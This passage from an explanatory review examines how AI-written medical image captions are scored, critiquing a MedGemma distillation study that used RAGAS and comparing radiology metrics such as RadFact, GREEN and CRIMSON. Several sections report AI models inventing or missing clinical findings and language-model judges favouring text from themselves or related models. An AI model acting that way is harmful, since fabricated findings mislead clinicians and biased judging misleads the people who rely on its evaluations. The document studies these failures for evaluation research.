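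The gains in faithfulness also don't track the gains in classification across the three kinds of image. After fine-tuning, MedGemma classified 23 more skin images correctly but only five more retinal images, while faithfulness rose by 0.13 for skin and 0.27 for retinal images. If better reading of the images explained the rise in faithfulness, we'd expect skin to show the larger gain. Three comparisons are too few to establish a rule, and skin descriptions may be harder to match. Still, imitation of GPT-5's writing style explains the result at least as well as better reading does.

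The rise in skin correctness is stronger evidence that the content changed too. Correctness rose by 0.28, while a rise in embedding similarity from 0.7 to 0.9 would add only 0.05 at the default weights. Most of the gain must have come from claims, so the fine-tuned captions contained more of what GPT-5 wrote. But those claims could include the image type and stock remarks about a disease as well as findings specific to the image.

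The best evidence of better image reading is classification accuracy, which uses the collections' own labels rather than RAGAS. For skin, it rose from 6 correct images out of 68 to 29. Random guessing among seven equally common classes would get about 10 right. The original model did worse than that, perhaps because it didn't always use the required label names. If so, part of the gain came from learning the names. But 29 is far above chance, so the fine-tuned model could tell some of the lesions apart, although it misclassified the other 39.

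A judge may also favour text that resembles its own. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, trained small student models on answers written by GPT-4o or Gemini 1.5 Flash, then had those two models compare the students' answers. Each judge tended to prefer the student trained on its own answers. For students built on Mistral-7B, a judge's win rate for its own student was on average 23.6% above the mean of the two judges' win rates. The excess was 8.9% when the judge and teacher were different models in the same series, and 2.8% when they came from different series in the same family. In a later test, rewriting the answers to remove their style reduced the bias for one pair of models from 17.5% to 9.0%.

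If GPT-4o mini was the judge in the MedGemma study, the 2.8% case is probably the closest comparison. A RAGAS judge also assesses one claim at a time, which leaves less room for preference than choosing the better of two answers, so this bias is probably small here. The more serious problem is that even an impartial judge would have measured how closely the captions agreed with GPT-5.

### How far can GPT-5's descriptions be trusted?

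Closeness to GPT-5's descriptions would be good evidence of accuracy if those descriptions were reliably correct. The filter makes that somewhat more likely, but it checks only the class label. A chest description with the correct label "effusion" passes even if it puts the effusion on the wrong side and reports an enlarged heart that isn't there.

Lucky guesses also pass the filter. As an invented example, suppose GPT-5 recognises 30% of skin lesions and guesses evenly among the seven categories for the other 70%. It would guess correctly on another 10% of the lesions, so a quarter of the pairs that pass would have a label that GPT-5 guessed, and it may have written the description to fit that guess. Lee and colleagues don't report what share of GPT-5's outputs passed, but they say its accuracy was lower on chest X-rays.

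GPT-5's findings and its conclusion can also disagree. *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025) describes a case in which GPT-5 noted a slender heart and low, flattened diaphragms on an abnormal chest X-ray. These are signs of overinflated lungs, but GPT-5 concluded that the X-ray was normal. A label filter could catch that case because the conclusion was wrong, but it would miss wrong findings that come with a correct conclusion.

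A test of the later GPT-5.1 suggests that such errors may be common. In *HalluCXR*, Wang and Li (2026) gave several models 856 chest X-rays and used software to compare their outputs with labels extracted from radiologists' reports. The software flagged an invented or missed finding in 29.8% of GPT-5.1's outputs when the prompt asked whether one particular finding was present, and in 86.9% when it asked for a description of all the findings. The second figure may be too high, because the software counts a real abnormality as invented if the radiologist didn't mention it. Wang and Li also tested a different model from Lee and colleagues and didn't restrict the test to X-rays that the model had classified correctly. Even so, a long description can contain many more errors than a single label, and Lee and colleagues checked only the label.

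Errors in the teacher's descriptions can even raise the student's faithfulness score. Suppose GPT-5 usually mentions hard exudates, which are yellowish fatty deposits, when it grades retinopathy as moderate, whether or not the photograph shows them. MedGemma learns to do the same from the training captions. When both models mention exudates on a test image that has none, RAGAS counts MedGemma's claim as supported. The original model might correctly have left exudates out, but that would not have raised its faithfulness score.

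The filter also limited the test set to images that GPT-5 classified correctly. Images that were hard for GPT-5 are missing, including every image from the five chest classes that Lee and colleagues dropped. GPT-5 probably describes such images less well, and a model trained to imitate it may too. The test therefore doesn't measure how accurate MedGemma's captions would be for the images that clinicians submit.

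### Checks closer to the image

No clinician rated the captions in the study. MedGemma's developers did have a radiologist compare its chest X-ray reports and the original ones with the images and rate both on a five-point scale. The radiologist knew which reports came from the model, which could have influenced the ratings. But the *MedGemma Technical Report* points out that this kind of rating can separate major from minor problems and allow for mistakes in the original report. *Comparative Evaluation of Generative AI Models for Chest Radiograph Report Generation* (2025) also graded reports by MedGemma, four other models and radiologists, using RADPEER, a scale radiologists use to review one another's readings. Because that study graded the radiologists' reports, it didn't have to assume they were correct.

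RAGAS has a score that uses the image, though Lee and colleagues don't mention it. Ragas' *Multi modal faithfulness* describes a judge that receives the answer along with images, text or both, and gives a 1 if these support every claim and a 0 otherwise. The score is coarse, since a caption with one unsupported claim in twenty gets the same 0 as one with no supported claims. The judge also has to be able to read the medical image, and a study would have to leave out GPT-5's description, because a claim can pass if either the image or the text supports it. But with the image alone as context, the score would at least measure whether the image supports the caption.

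A simpler check would be to score each fine-tuned caption against GPT-5's description of a different image with the same label. This could show how much of the RAGAS gain came from shared habits of description. If retinal faithfulness stayed near 0.57, the captions would be matching GPT-5's usual description of that grade of disease rather than details specific to the photograph.

### Figures that conflict or may be due to chance

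Lee and colleagues give no confidence intervals, and some of the gains rest on very few images. Correct answers rose from 26 to 31 on retinal images and from 21 to 26 on chest images. Suppose only five answers changed in each case, all for the better. If fine-tuning had no real effect, five changes would still all go in the same direction, better or worse, about 6% of the time. The evidence is weaker if the fine-tuned model also lost some images that the original got right. The skin gain of 23 images is too large for chance to plausibly explain.

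The paper's classification figures are also inconsistent. The F1 score for skin, which measures class labels rather than claims, rises from 0.0676 to 0.4166 in the text but from 0.0711 to 0.4870 in the table. In five of the table's six rows, F1 equals precision to four decimal places even though recall differs. A copying error seems more likely than a coincidence.

The text and the table also conflict over balanced accuracy, the average of the recall for each class. The text reports that it improved for retinal and chest images. The table has no column for it, but the paper defines the recall column as the same average, and that figure falls from 0.6755 to 0.6675 for retinal images and from 0.6650 to 0.5757 for chest images. If the test set had equal numbers of images in each class, this average would also equal ordinary accuracy, yet the original model's retinal accuracy was only 0.52. The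 accuracy figures are safer to use because each corresponds to a whole number of correct images.

### What the study supports

Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the quality of the teacher model, GPT-5, limits the student, MedGemma, which can pick up GPT-5's errors and biases. They also say that they tested only three kinds of image, and that GPT-5's lower accuracy on chest X-rays left them with a smaller and perhaps less varied training set. In fact, the chest and retinal sets both had 500 pairs, though the chest set had 50 per class and the retinal set had 100. Their list of limitations omits the lack of clinicians' ratings and the use of GPT-5's text as the standard for scoring.

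The RAGAS results are good evidence that distillation worked in the narrow sense that, on images outside its training set, the fine-tuned model's descriptions agreed more closely with GPT-5's than the original model's did. That is useful to a company that wants a small model on its own servers, and Google's *Elevating national guideline inquiries with MedGemma's multimodal reasoning* says the change cut AskCPG's running costs for the model by over 60%. The claim that hallucination fell needs evidence from the images, which RAGAS did not use.

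The study also didn't test whether the new captions improve the retrieval of guideline passages, which was the reason for writing them. Lee and colleagues leave that to future work. Yet Google says AskCPG's image feature launched in July 2025, three months before the paper, and that over a thousand Malaysian health professionals now use the service each month. Google also mentions internal evaluations that found better reliability and closer agreement with the guidelines, but gives no figures for either.

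## How stable are RAGAS scores, and do they match human judgement?

Lee and colleagues reported that fine-tuning raised MedGemma's faithfulness score by 0.13 to 0.27. That rise means little if the score can vary as much for the same caption, or if people who check the same claims disagree with the metric. The 2023 WikiEval test can't settle either point because it only checked which of two very different answers scored higher. Later studies were more detailed, but they tested written answers rather than captions, often outside medicine.

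### One caption, several scores

Caption A, "Frontal chest radiograph. Small right pleural effusion. No pneumothorax. Normal heart size", scored 0.75 for faithfulness when each sentence counted as one claim. The context supports three of the four claims, but it puts the effusion on the left. If the judge splits "frontal chest radiograph" into three claims (the image is a radiograph, it shows the chest, the view is frontal), the context supports five of six, which gives 0.83. If the judge instead joins the effusion and the pneumothorax into one claim, that whole claim fails, even though the part about the pneumothorax is correct. The context then supports two of three claims, which gives 0.67.

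If s of a caption's n claims are supported, its score is s/n. Splitting one supported claim into k supported claims changes the score to (s + k − 1)/(n + k − 1), which is higher whenever the caption contains an unsupported claim. Joining a supported claim to an unsupported one changes the score to (s − 1)/(n − 1), which is lower, because the combined claim counts as unsupported.

These effects partly cancel over many captions if the judge splits captions into claims erratically, but not if one model's style yields more claims that are easy to get right, such as the image type and body part, which MedGemma learned from GPT-5 to state. Suppose a caption makes ten claims, four of them supported, and fine-tuning only adds the words "Frontal chest radiograph". Faithfulness rises from 0.40 to 5/11, or 0.45, if the judge counts the phrase as one supported claim, and to 7/13, or 0.54, if it counts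 three. The actual rise on chest X-rays was from 0.40 to 0.53, and the scores alone can't rule out that added phrases like this caused it.

In *Evaluation of RAG Metrics for Question Answering in the Telecom Domain*, Roychowdhury, Soman and colleagues (2024) changed the RAGAS library to save the judge's intermediate output. They saw that the judge split statements unevenly, paraphrasing simple ones into several claims and leaving complex ones partly whole. They still found that faithfulness scores generally agreed with their manual evaluation.

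In *MedScore*, Huang, DeLucia and colleagues (2025) measured how much the splitting method matters for medical text. They had Llama 3.1 add explanations and sympathetic remarks to doctors' replies to 300 questions from Reddit's AskDocs forum. They split these answers into claims with three methods: FActScore's, which came from work on biographies; VeriScore's, which tries to extract only checkable claims; and their own, MedScore. The percentages below are the average share of claims a model accepted as true, which depends on what it checked them against.

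| | FActScore | MedScore | VeriScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims per answer | 28.6 | 13.6 | 3.9 |
| Checked against the doctor's own reply | 81% | 93% | 94% |
| Checked against medical literature | 45% | 63% | 65% |
| Checked against GPT-4o's own knowledge | 32% | 70% | 82% |

Every column uses the same answers, except that VeriScore's percentages leave out 44 in which it found no claims. The row for the doctor's own reply is the closest to RAGAS, since it checks claims against a supplied text. In that row, the choice of splitting method changes the score by 13 points. The gap is 50 points when GPT-4o relies on its own knowledge, partly because it rejects claims such as "I spoke to your doctor", which no medical source could confirm.

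Captions contain little chatter of that kind, but they do contain conditions and hedges. FActScore's method extracted the claim that the tests are rare from an answer in which doctors might recommend a specialist *if* the tests were rare. A judge could likewise turn "possible effusion or scarring" into "there is an effusion" and mark a suitably cautious caption wrong. RAGAS's rule that each claim must be understandable by itself doesn't prevent a judge from dropping hedges.

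Huang and colleagues also checked the claims from three answers by hand. They judged 14 of FActScore's 75 claims valid, 28 of MedScore's 39, and 9 of VeriScore's 10. Three answers is a tiny sample, but the counts suggest that VeriScore's high percentages come partly from leaving out most of what the answers contained.

### A definition for conversations with patients

He, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *ASTRID*, question whether splitting into claims suits clinical answers in the first place. Most of them worked at Ufonia, a company whose automated assistant phones patients after cataract surgery. They accept that claims help with very short answers, which mean little alone, but they make three objections:

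- Rewriting an answer as short statements often loses clinical nuance.
- The judge builds the statements from the patient's question as well as the answer, so a false assumption in the question can end up in a claim attributed to the system.
- The score penalises sympathy and follow-up questions, because no medical document supports them.

The loss of nuance matters most for captions, where the meaning can depend entirely on a side, a size or the word "possible". Captions rarely express sympathy, but a general-purpose model may add disclaimers or advice, which RAGAS also penalises.

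Their alternative, conversational faithfulness, uses whole sentences. The judge first picks out the sentences that contain information, then decides whether the context supports each one:

conversational faithfulness = supported informative sentences / all informative sentences

An answer with no informative sentences scores 1. If the judge returns more verdicts than there are informative sentences, which signals a counting error, the answer scores 0.

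He and colleagues tested this on 102 questions from calls with 120 patients at two UK hospitals. Three language models answered each question using texts about cataract surgery that two eye surgeons had helped to prepare. The researchers kept the 206 answers with conversational elements. Two people saw each answer and its context, but not the question, and used their own judgement to decide whether the answer was faithful. The researchers selected 74 faithful and 74 unfaithful answers from these and added 90 answers to questions outside the assistant's scope. Finally, people applied both definitions by hand.

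| Agreement with people's own sense of faithfulness | Claim-based definition | Conversational definition |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.83 | 0.98 |
| Pearson correlation | 0.57 | 0.90 |
| Kendall's tau | 0.50 | 0.84 |

The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen faithful answer scores higher than a randomly chosen unfaithful one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The new definition has a clearly higher AUC, but the test data favoured it because the researchers had removed the cataract-call answers that lacked conversational elements. The gap would probably be smaller on captions, which have few such elements.

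Because people did the scoring, these figures concern the definitions and not any judge's skill. When eight language models applied the conversational definition, the most accurate, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, matched the human labels 72% of the time. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash each reached 69%, and Llama 3 8B only 39%. All eight are old models by now. But the drop from 0.98 to these figures shows that a good definition doesn't guarantee a good score. (One is an AUC and the others are accuracies, so the comparison is rough.)

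ASTRID's two other scores measure whether the retrieved context is relevant and whether the system declines to answer when it should. The refusal score is needed because a system that refuses every question gets a perfect conversational faithfulness score. He and colleagues trained simple classifiers to predict two eye surgeons' ratings from the three scores and whether the question was in scope. The classifiers reached an average F1 of about 0.84 for harm and 0.72 for helpfulness, but 0.08 for answers that were "slightly" inappropriate. The test set had only about 23 answers. Clinicians had deliberately written some of the bad ones, so subtler harm may be harder to detect.

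Using whole sentences wouldn't solve the splitting problem for captions. Under the new definition, caption A scores 0.75 when written as four sentences but would score 0 as one. The score depends on the captioning model's punctuation, though punctuation is at least visible and repeatable.

### Agreement on individual claims

The most direct way to test RAGAS's second step is to have people check the same claims as the judge. *ragR* (Rehman, Lu and colleagues, 2026) did this for its own version of the RAGAS scores, written for the statistical language R. The judge, GPT-4o mini, which is also the RAGAS default, scored answers to 30 questions about each of three documents: an anatomy textbook, a policy brief on social media, and *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*. Two people independently checked all 383 claims against the same retrieved passages.

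| Document | Claims | Agreement between the two people | Kappa | Agreement of judge with people | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anatomy textbook | 131 | 95.4% | 0.60 | 90.1% | 0.26 |
| Policy brief | 175 | 95.4% | 0.62 | 93.1% | −0.01 |
| *Alice* | 77 | 96.1% | 0.75 | 90.3% | 0.30 |

Cohen's kappa corrects agreement for chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

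Suppose people mark 5 claims out of 100 as unsupported, and the judge marks a different 5. The judge has missed every error and raised five false alarms, but it still agrees with people on 90% of the claims. Two raters who each marked 5% of claims at random would agree on 90.5% on average, so kappa is slightly below zero.

Finding unsupported claims is the main reason to use a faithfulness score, and the judge was much worse at it than a second person. Rehman and colleagues nevertheless describe the judge's agreement as strong to very strong. They correctly note that kappa tends to be low when nearly all claims are supported, and they also report Gwet's AC1, which is less sensitive to this imbalance. The judge's AC1 was between 0.89 and 0.93, but the useless judge in the example would also get 0.89. The two people faced the same imbalance but reached kappas of 0.60 to 0.75.

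The averages were closer. On the anatomy questions, the judge's mean faithfulness score was 0.83 and the people's was 0.92; on *Alice*, the scores were 0.89 and 0.91. But people rated the anatomy answers as slightly more faithful than the *Alice* answers, while the judge rated them as less faithful. Only the anatomy part used medical text, and textbook questions are very different from image captions. The judge had also split the answers into claims before people checked them, so the study doesn't measure errors in splitting.

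Mohammadi (2026), in *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, found the opposite fault, that RAGAS flags too much. This small pilot from November 2026 used three-part questions about UK immigration, education and software, with reference material that often covered only some of the parts. Mohammadi labelled 20 of the responses by hand, then scored them with RAGAS, using Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge. All 20 scored below 1, including five that Mohammadi had judged clean, and no cut-off separated the clean responses from the others.

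RAGAS counted advice, sums worked out from supplied figures, and "I don't have that information" as unsupported. As Mohammadi says, this follows from what RAGAS measures. But it would lower a caption's score for saying that the left lung base is too blurred to assess if the context doesn't mention the blur. A score below 1 is therefore weak evidence that a caption contains a false statement. One person labelled the 20 responses, and none of the material was medical.

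### What a correlation can hide

Most studies ask people to score whole answers, then correlate those scores with the metric's. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (Levy, Shlomov and Choshen, 2026) had two experts rate the faithfulness of 50 answers to general-knowledge questions on a scale from 0 to 1. RAGAS scores, with GPT-5.1 as the judge, had Pearson correlations of 0.83 and 0.77 with the two experts' scores, compared with 0.96 between the experts. The RAGAS score was within 0.1 of the first expert's on 54% of the answers, and the second expert's score was that close to the first's on 80%.

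This is the best result for RAGAS in any of these comparisons with human judgement. It also reflects any errors in splitting answers into claims, because the experts rated whole answers rather than claims that had already been split. The use of a stronger judge than GPT-4o mini may explain part of the result. The answers also differed widely in faithfulness, which makes a high correlation easier to get.

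*Fine-Tuning, Retrieval-Augmented Generation, and Hybrid Large Language Models for Postoperative Decision Support* illustrates the effect of that spread. A language-model judge (not identified as RAGAS) and one clinical expert rated the faithfulness of answers from four systems. Their rank correlation was 0.90 for the weakest system, whose scores had a standard deviation of 1.70, and 0.73 for the best, whose standard deviation was 0.84. The judge may not have been any worse on the better system, because small disagreements change the order more when most answers are good. A correlation measured on poor captions may therefore overstate how well a score will rank good ones.

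RAGAS looks weakest in close comparisons. Levy and colleagues took 123 pairs of answers, mostly with similar RAGAS scores, from 12 versions of a question-answering system, and had two language models pick the more faithful answer in each pair. The models called 79% of the comparisons ties. The resulting ranking of the 12 versions had a correlation of −0.36 with the RAGAS ranking. With only 12 versions, that could easily be chance, but it gives no support for ranking similar systems by small differences in faithfulness scores.

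A high correlation can also come from the questions rather than the answers. In *Evaluating RAG Metrics in Applied Contexts*, Brabant (2026) studied one system that answered 96 questions in French about a telecoms business. Two evaluators rated each answer from 1 to 5, and their ratings correlated at 0.85. Brabant then compared the average ratings with scores from four libraries, including Ragas.

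One score from the RAGChecker library, meant to assess only the retrieved passages, correlated at nearly 0.7 with human ratings of the answers. Brabant doubts that retrieval quality alone could explain such a high correlation and suggests that the score partly reflects how easy each question is. A score that measured only difficulty would correlate with human ratings, because easy questions get better answers, but it would be the same for every system.

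The same mistake is possible with captions. Suppose half of a set of X-rays are normal, and a metric gives 0.9 to any caption of a normal X-ray and 0.5 to any caption of an abnormal one. Models usually describe normal X-rays better, so the scores would correlate with radiologists' ratings even though a good captioning model and a bad one would score the same. Brabant recommends including at least two systems in a study that compares scores with human ratings, so that researchers can compare the systems' answers to the same question.

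In Brabant's test, the scores called "faithfulness" or "hallucination" correlated only weakly with the evaluators' ratings. The evaluators rated whether answers were correct and relevant, and an answer can faithfully repeat the wrong passage, so the weak correlation doesn't show that the judges computed the scores badly. Roychowdhury and colleagues saw a similar gap in telecoms. Experts judged 74% of one model's answers correct when faithfulness was above 0.7, and 87% when the claim F1 against a reference answer was above 0.7.

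There is little evidence from text close to radiology. *Evaluation of a retrieval-augmented generation system* tested answers drawn from a Japanese hospital's nuclear medicine manuals. Expert ratings and automated scores showed limited agreement, but the study still suggests using RAGAS to compare systems with each other. *MedRAGChecker* (2026), a claim-checking method for biomedical answers, gave average faithfulness scores similar to those from RAGAS. But adding a check against a database of biomedical facts raised agreement with people from 63.4% to 69.8% on claims the paper calls "decision-flip", so methods with similar averages may still differ in how well they judge the claims that matter.

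### Changing the judge

Levy and colleagues rescored 80 answers with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in place of GPT-5.1. The mean barely changed, from 0.88 to 0.86, but Kendall's tau between the two sets of scores was only 0.38, and a third of the scores differed by more than 0.1. Claude Opus 4.7 then graded 220 answers. The means were again close, at 0.70 for Opus and 0.73 for GPT-5.1, but the correlation was 0.44. Opus graded whole answers in steps of 0.25 instead of counting claims, which explains some of the disagreement. On this evidence, an average over many answers is much more stable than the score of any one answer.

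Changing the judge can still shift average scores considerably. Mohammadi used a custom judge, not RAGAS, to identify correct answers with an added unsupported claim. When the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5 replaced Haiku 4.5 as the judge, the share of such answers rose from 25% to 56% for Haiku and from 26% to 41% for Llama 3.1 8B. Under the Haiku judge, Haiku handled 10 percentage points more of the question parts correctly than Llama did. Under the Sonnet judge, the difference was −2 points, with a confidence interval from −11 to 8, so which model appeared better depended on the judge.

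Many of the disputed claims slightly overstated the source. For example, where a source said "most programmes require 6.5" in a language test, one response said that 6.5 was required. The equivalent in radiology is writing "effusion" where the reference text has "possible effusion". Mohammadi found such cases hard for both people and LLM judges.

The judge's instructions also affect how well it agrees with human labels. Under the first set of rules, Mohammadi's labels matched the judge's on 28 of 30 question parts. Under revised rules with a new category for added claims, agreement on a new sample fell to 18 of 30, though five of the twelve disagreements were Mohammadi's mistakes. With clearer rules and a third sample, agreement was 20 of 30. An agreement figure measured with one prompt or version of RAGAS may not hold for another.

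### Changing the captioning prompt or the embedding model

Changing the prompt given to the model under test can change its faithfulness score as much as fine-tuning does. Levy and colleagues compared a prompt for one-sentence answers with one that asked for the supporting passage for each claim. With the same questions and judge, the second prompt raised faithfulness from 0.61 to 0.77 in one system and by a similar amount in two others. These increases are larger than MedGemma's gains on skin and chest images.

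Longer answers don't always score higher, though. In a separate test, Levy and colleagues used three prompts that differed only in requested length, with 50 questions each.

| Prompt | Average length in tokens | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| One short sentence | 40 | 0.82 |
| No guidance on length | 62 | 0.86 |
| In detail, with supporting facts | 249 | 0.64 |

In this test the long answers scored worst, and each extra 100 tokens lowered the score by about 0.13. The tests probably differ because a request for sources keeps the model close to the context, while a request for detail leads it to add material. When Levy and colleagues adjusted the scores for length, the order reversed, with detailed answers at 0.82 and short ones at 0.71. That adjustment is shaky, because the prompt largely determined the length. But the test gives good reason not to compare a model that writes one-line captions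 with one that writes paragraphs on faithfulness alone.

Even an unchanged prompt can produce different answers on different days. Researchers often try to make a model's output repeatable by setting its temperature, which controls how randomly it picks words, to zero. When Mohammadi did this with the models under test, their answers agreed within a day but not from one day to another. In one case, nine of ten runs led to the same verdicts, but all three runs six days later led to the opposite verdicts.

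The choice of embedding model affects answer relevancy and the similarity part of answer correctness. Roychowdhury and colleagues used four embedding models with the same answering model. The table covers only questions for which the system retrieved the right passage, about 500 per row.

| Embedding model | Faithfulness | Answer relevancy | Answer correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| BGE | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.76 |
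| BGE, trained further on telecoms text | 0.91 | 0.55 | 0.71 |
| LLM-Embedder | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.79 |
| LLM-Embedder, trained further on telecoms text | 0.91 | 0.70 | 0.75 |

Faithfulness stays at 0.91 because it doesn't use embeddings. Relevancy ranges from 0.55 to 0.90, and the further training lowered it even though the models got better at finding the right passage. Correctness varies less because similarity has a weight of only 0.25 in its score.

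Lee and colleagues don't name their embedding model, so readers can't tell whether MedGemma's highest relevancy score, 0.56, is low. The scores before and after fine-tuning can still be compared fairly if they used the same embedding model throughout, but comparing them with another study's relevancy scores would be meaningless.

### Do judges favour their own answers?

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), whom Mohammadi cites, showed that language models can recognise and favour text they wrote themselves. Mohammadi's results are consistent with this. Of the added claims that the Sonnet judge found, the Haiku judge missed more when Haiku had written the answers. But the two answering models write differently, and Mohammadi concludes that general leniency explains most of the gap. Both judges also came from Anthropic, so a bias they shared would not have shown up.

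Other results are evidence against a strong bias toward a judge's own model family. Levy and colleagues kept the retrieved passages, the prompt and the GPT-5.1 judge fixed, and changed only the model that wrote the answers. In all four systems they tested, the average score was 0.03 to 0.18 higher when Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the answers than when GPT-5.1 did. In *Retrieval-augmented generation elevates local LLM quality in radiology contrast media consultation*, GPT-4o ranked a version of Llama 3.2 with access to retrieved documents above GPT-4o mini, a model from its own family, while the radiologist preferred GPT-4o mini. That study evaluated medical text but did not use RAGAS.

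Neither result rules out self-preference, since Sonnet's answers might have deserved an even larger lead. Levy and colleagues suspect slight self-preference in their human check, where RAGAS scores averaged 0.02 higher than one expert's and 0.06 higher than the other's, but a judge that is lenient towards every model's answers would produce the same pattern. The possible bias is a reason for caution in a captioning study whose judge and teacher model come from the same family, but these studies offer firmer evidence that the prompt, the length of the text and the strength of the judge change the scores.

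## How do judges built for radiology find and weigh errors?

RAGAS gives "frontal chest radiograph" the same weight as "small left pleural effusion", and its faithfulness score doesn't count omissions. Several research groups have built LLM-judged metrics for radiology reports to address one or both problems. Like RAGAS, these metrics compare the generated text with a reference text and don't use the image.

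The three captions used earlier to illustrate RAGAS show how these judges differ. The reference text is "Frontal chest radiograph. Small left pleural effusion. No pneumothorax. Normal heart size." Caption A puts the effusion on the right, caption B leaves it out, and caption C adds an invented mass in the right lung.

### RadFact: checking in both directions

In *MAIRA-2*, Bannur, Bouzid and colleagues (2024) describe RadFact, a metric they developed to test their report-writing model. As in RAGAS, a language model first splits the text into claims, but RadFact's prompt sets stricter limits on what to keep. Each claim must describe a single finding, present or absent, that a reader could check on a chest X-ray. The model must drop recommendations, remarks on image quality, and speculation such as "highly suggestive of pneumonia". In the prompt's example, a sentence about the patient's position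 during the X-ray yields no claims.

The judge, Llama 3 70B, then receives one claim from the generated report and all the claims from the reference text. It picks the reference claims that serve as evidence and decides whether they support the generated claim. It repeats this for every generated claim, then checks each reference claim against the generated report in the same way. Precision is the share of generated claims that are supported, and recall is the share of reference claims that are supported.

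The two directions can give different results for the same pair of claims. "There is persistent consolidation in the left lung base" implies that consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material) is present there, but its presence doesn't imply that it has persisted. Several claims can also jointly support a claim that none of them supports alone. For example, "left pleural effusion" and "right pleural effusion" together support "bilateral pleural effusions".

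RadFact would probably drop "frontal chest radiograph", which leaves three claims in the reference text. Caption A then has a precision of 2/3, because the reference doesn't support the right-sided effusion, and a recall of 2/3, because the caption doesn't support the left-sided one. Caption B has a precision of 1 and a recall of 2/3. Caption C has a precision of 3/4 and a recall of 1. Recall reflects the omission that RAGAS faithfulness missed.

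RAGAS's factual correctness score would give the same numbers as RadFact if its judge also dropped the description of the view. So RadFact's main additions to RAGAS are its rules about what counts as a claim and the radiology examples that guide the judge. The rules keep a model from raising its score with easy statements about the type of image, as may have happened in the MedGemma study.

But the rules also remove some claims that matter. Bannur and colleagues compared reports before and after this step and found that it removed over 96% of mentions of pneumonia. Pneumonia is an interpretation of what the X-ray shows, and radiologists often word it as a suspicion, so the prompt treats it as speculation. If one text reads "opacity suggesting pneumonia" and the other reads "opacity suggesting a tumour", RadFact may reduce both to "opacity" and count a perfect match.

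RadFact also gives no partial credit. A report that correctly mentions a pneumothorax but wrongly describes it as unchanged gets nothing for that claim, the same as if it had invented the pneumothorax.

RadFact can also check where findings are if both texts come with boxes drawn on the image. It tests whether at least half of the area in a claim's boxes lies inside the boxes of its evidence. This could catch a caption that names the right finding but marks the wrong place, though someone first has to draw the reference boxes.

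### GREEN: naming the errors

A RAGAS verdict of 0 gives no indication of what kind of mistake the model made. The judge in Ostmeier, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *GREEN*, lists the errors and sorts them into six categories: a false finding, a missing finding, a wrong location, a wrong severity, a comparison with an earlier image that the reference text doesn't contain, and a missing comparison. It counts clinically significant and insignificant errors separately, and also counts the findings that match. The score is

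GREEN = matched findings / (matched findings + significant errors)

If there are no matched findings, the score is 0. Insignificant errors have no effect on it.

In a worked example, the reference text describes faint infiltrates (hazy patches) in the "upper middle" part of the right lung, and the generated text places them in the "upper dorsal" part. GPT-4 lists one significant location error and three matched findings, so the score is 3/4. It misses that the generated text also replaces "faint" with "subpleural" (next to the lung's lining). Ostmeier and colleagues used answers like this one to train the smaller model that computes GREEN, so that model could learn to miss such errors too.

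Caption A has two matched findings (no pneumothorax and normal heart size) and one significant error, so it scores 2/3. Caption B also scores 2/3 on GREEN, with an omission instead of the location error. RAGAS scores caption B higher on both faithfulness and correctness. The metrics differ because GREEN can count the wrong side as one error, while RAGAS correctness counts it as two, a false right-sided effusion and a missing left-sided one.

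That assumes the judge uses the location category. If it recorded a false finding and a missing finding instead, caption A would fall to 2/4. The prompt doesn't specify which to choose. It also includes the instruction "Evaluate only the findings that appear in both reports", which conflicts with the categories for false and missing findings. A judge that applied this instruction literally would ignore the omission and give caption B a perfect 1. GPT-4 evidently didn't generally apply it that way, because the errors include missing findings, but another judge might.

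The prompt doesn't define "clinically significant" either. If the judge considers the side of a small effusion insignificant, caption A's score rises from 0.67 to 1. There is no intermediate value, so a borderline decision can change a short caption's score substantially.

GREEN also produces a written summary, which RAGAS does not. The summary groups the judge's explanations across a whole test set and shows a typical one for each category. A developer might learn from it that the model often reports small right-sided effusions that are not there, which an average score of 0.23 would not show.

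### CRIMSON: weighing errors by their consequences

Missing a collapsed lung is much worse than missing a harmless extra rib, although a clinician might want both in the report. *FineRadScore*, an early attempt to grade errors more finely, prompts a language model to list the fewest line-by-line corrections that would turn the generated report into the reference text, and to rate the severity of each. In *CRIMSON*, Baharoon, Heintz and colleagues (2026) object that FineRadScore lets the model decide what counts as severe. They worked with heart and chest radiologists to write a guide for their own judge, which also receives the patient's age and the reason for the X-ray when these are available.

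CRIMSON's judge, GPT-5.2, extracts only the abnormal findings and gives each one a weight:

| Kind of finding | Weight | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent | 1 | Tension pneumothorax, in which trapped air presses on the heart and lungs |
| Actionable but not urgent | 0.5 | Lung nodule, moderate pleural effusion |
| Neither actionable nor urgent | 0.25 | Extra rib at the base of the neck |
| Expected or benign | 0 | Age-related changes in the spine |

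Context can change the weight. Calcium in the aortic wall gets 0 in a 75-year-old but may get 0.5 in a 25-year-old, because it is unusual at that age.

A finding that appears in both texts can still have errors in its details, such as its side, size, severity or certainty. Each significant error of this kind adds a penalty of 0.5, and the finding earns

credit = w × w / (w + total penalty)

where w is its weight. The score adds up the credits, subtracts the weights of the false findings, and divides by the total weight of the findings in the reference text:

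S = (total credit − weight of false findings) / weight of reference findings

Omissions lower the score because they earn no credit but their weight stays in the denominator. If S is negative, CRIMSON replaces it with −A/(1 + A), where A is the amount by which the weight of false findings exceeds the credit. This keeps the final score above −1 however many findings the model invents. If the reference text has no findings with weight, the score is 1 when the generated text adds no weighted findings and negative when it adds any.

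Suppose a patient has a tension pneumothorax and an extra rib. A report that mentions only the pneumothorax scores 1/1.25, or 0.8, and one that mentions only the rib scores 0.2. Recall with equal weights would be 0.5 for both reports.

Suppose the effusion and the invented mass each have a weight of 0.5. Caption A puts the effusion on the wrong side, so it gets partial credit of 0.5 × 0.5/(0.5 + 0.5) = 0.25, and its score is 0.25/0.5 = 0.5. Caption B gets no credit and no penalty, so it scores 0. Caption C gets the full 0.5 for the effusion but loses 0.5 for the mass, so it also scores 0.

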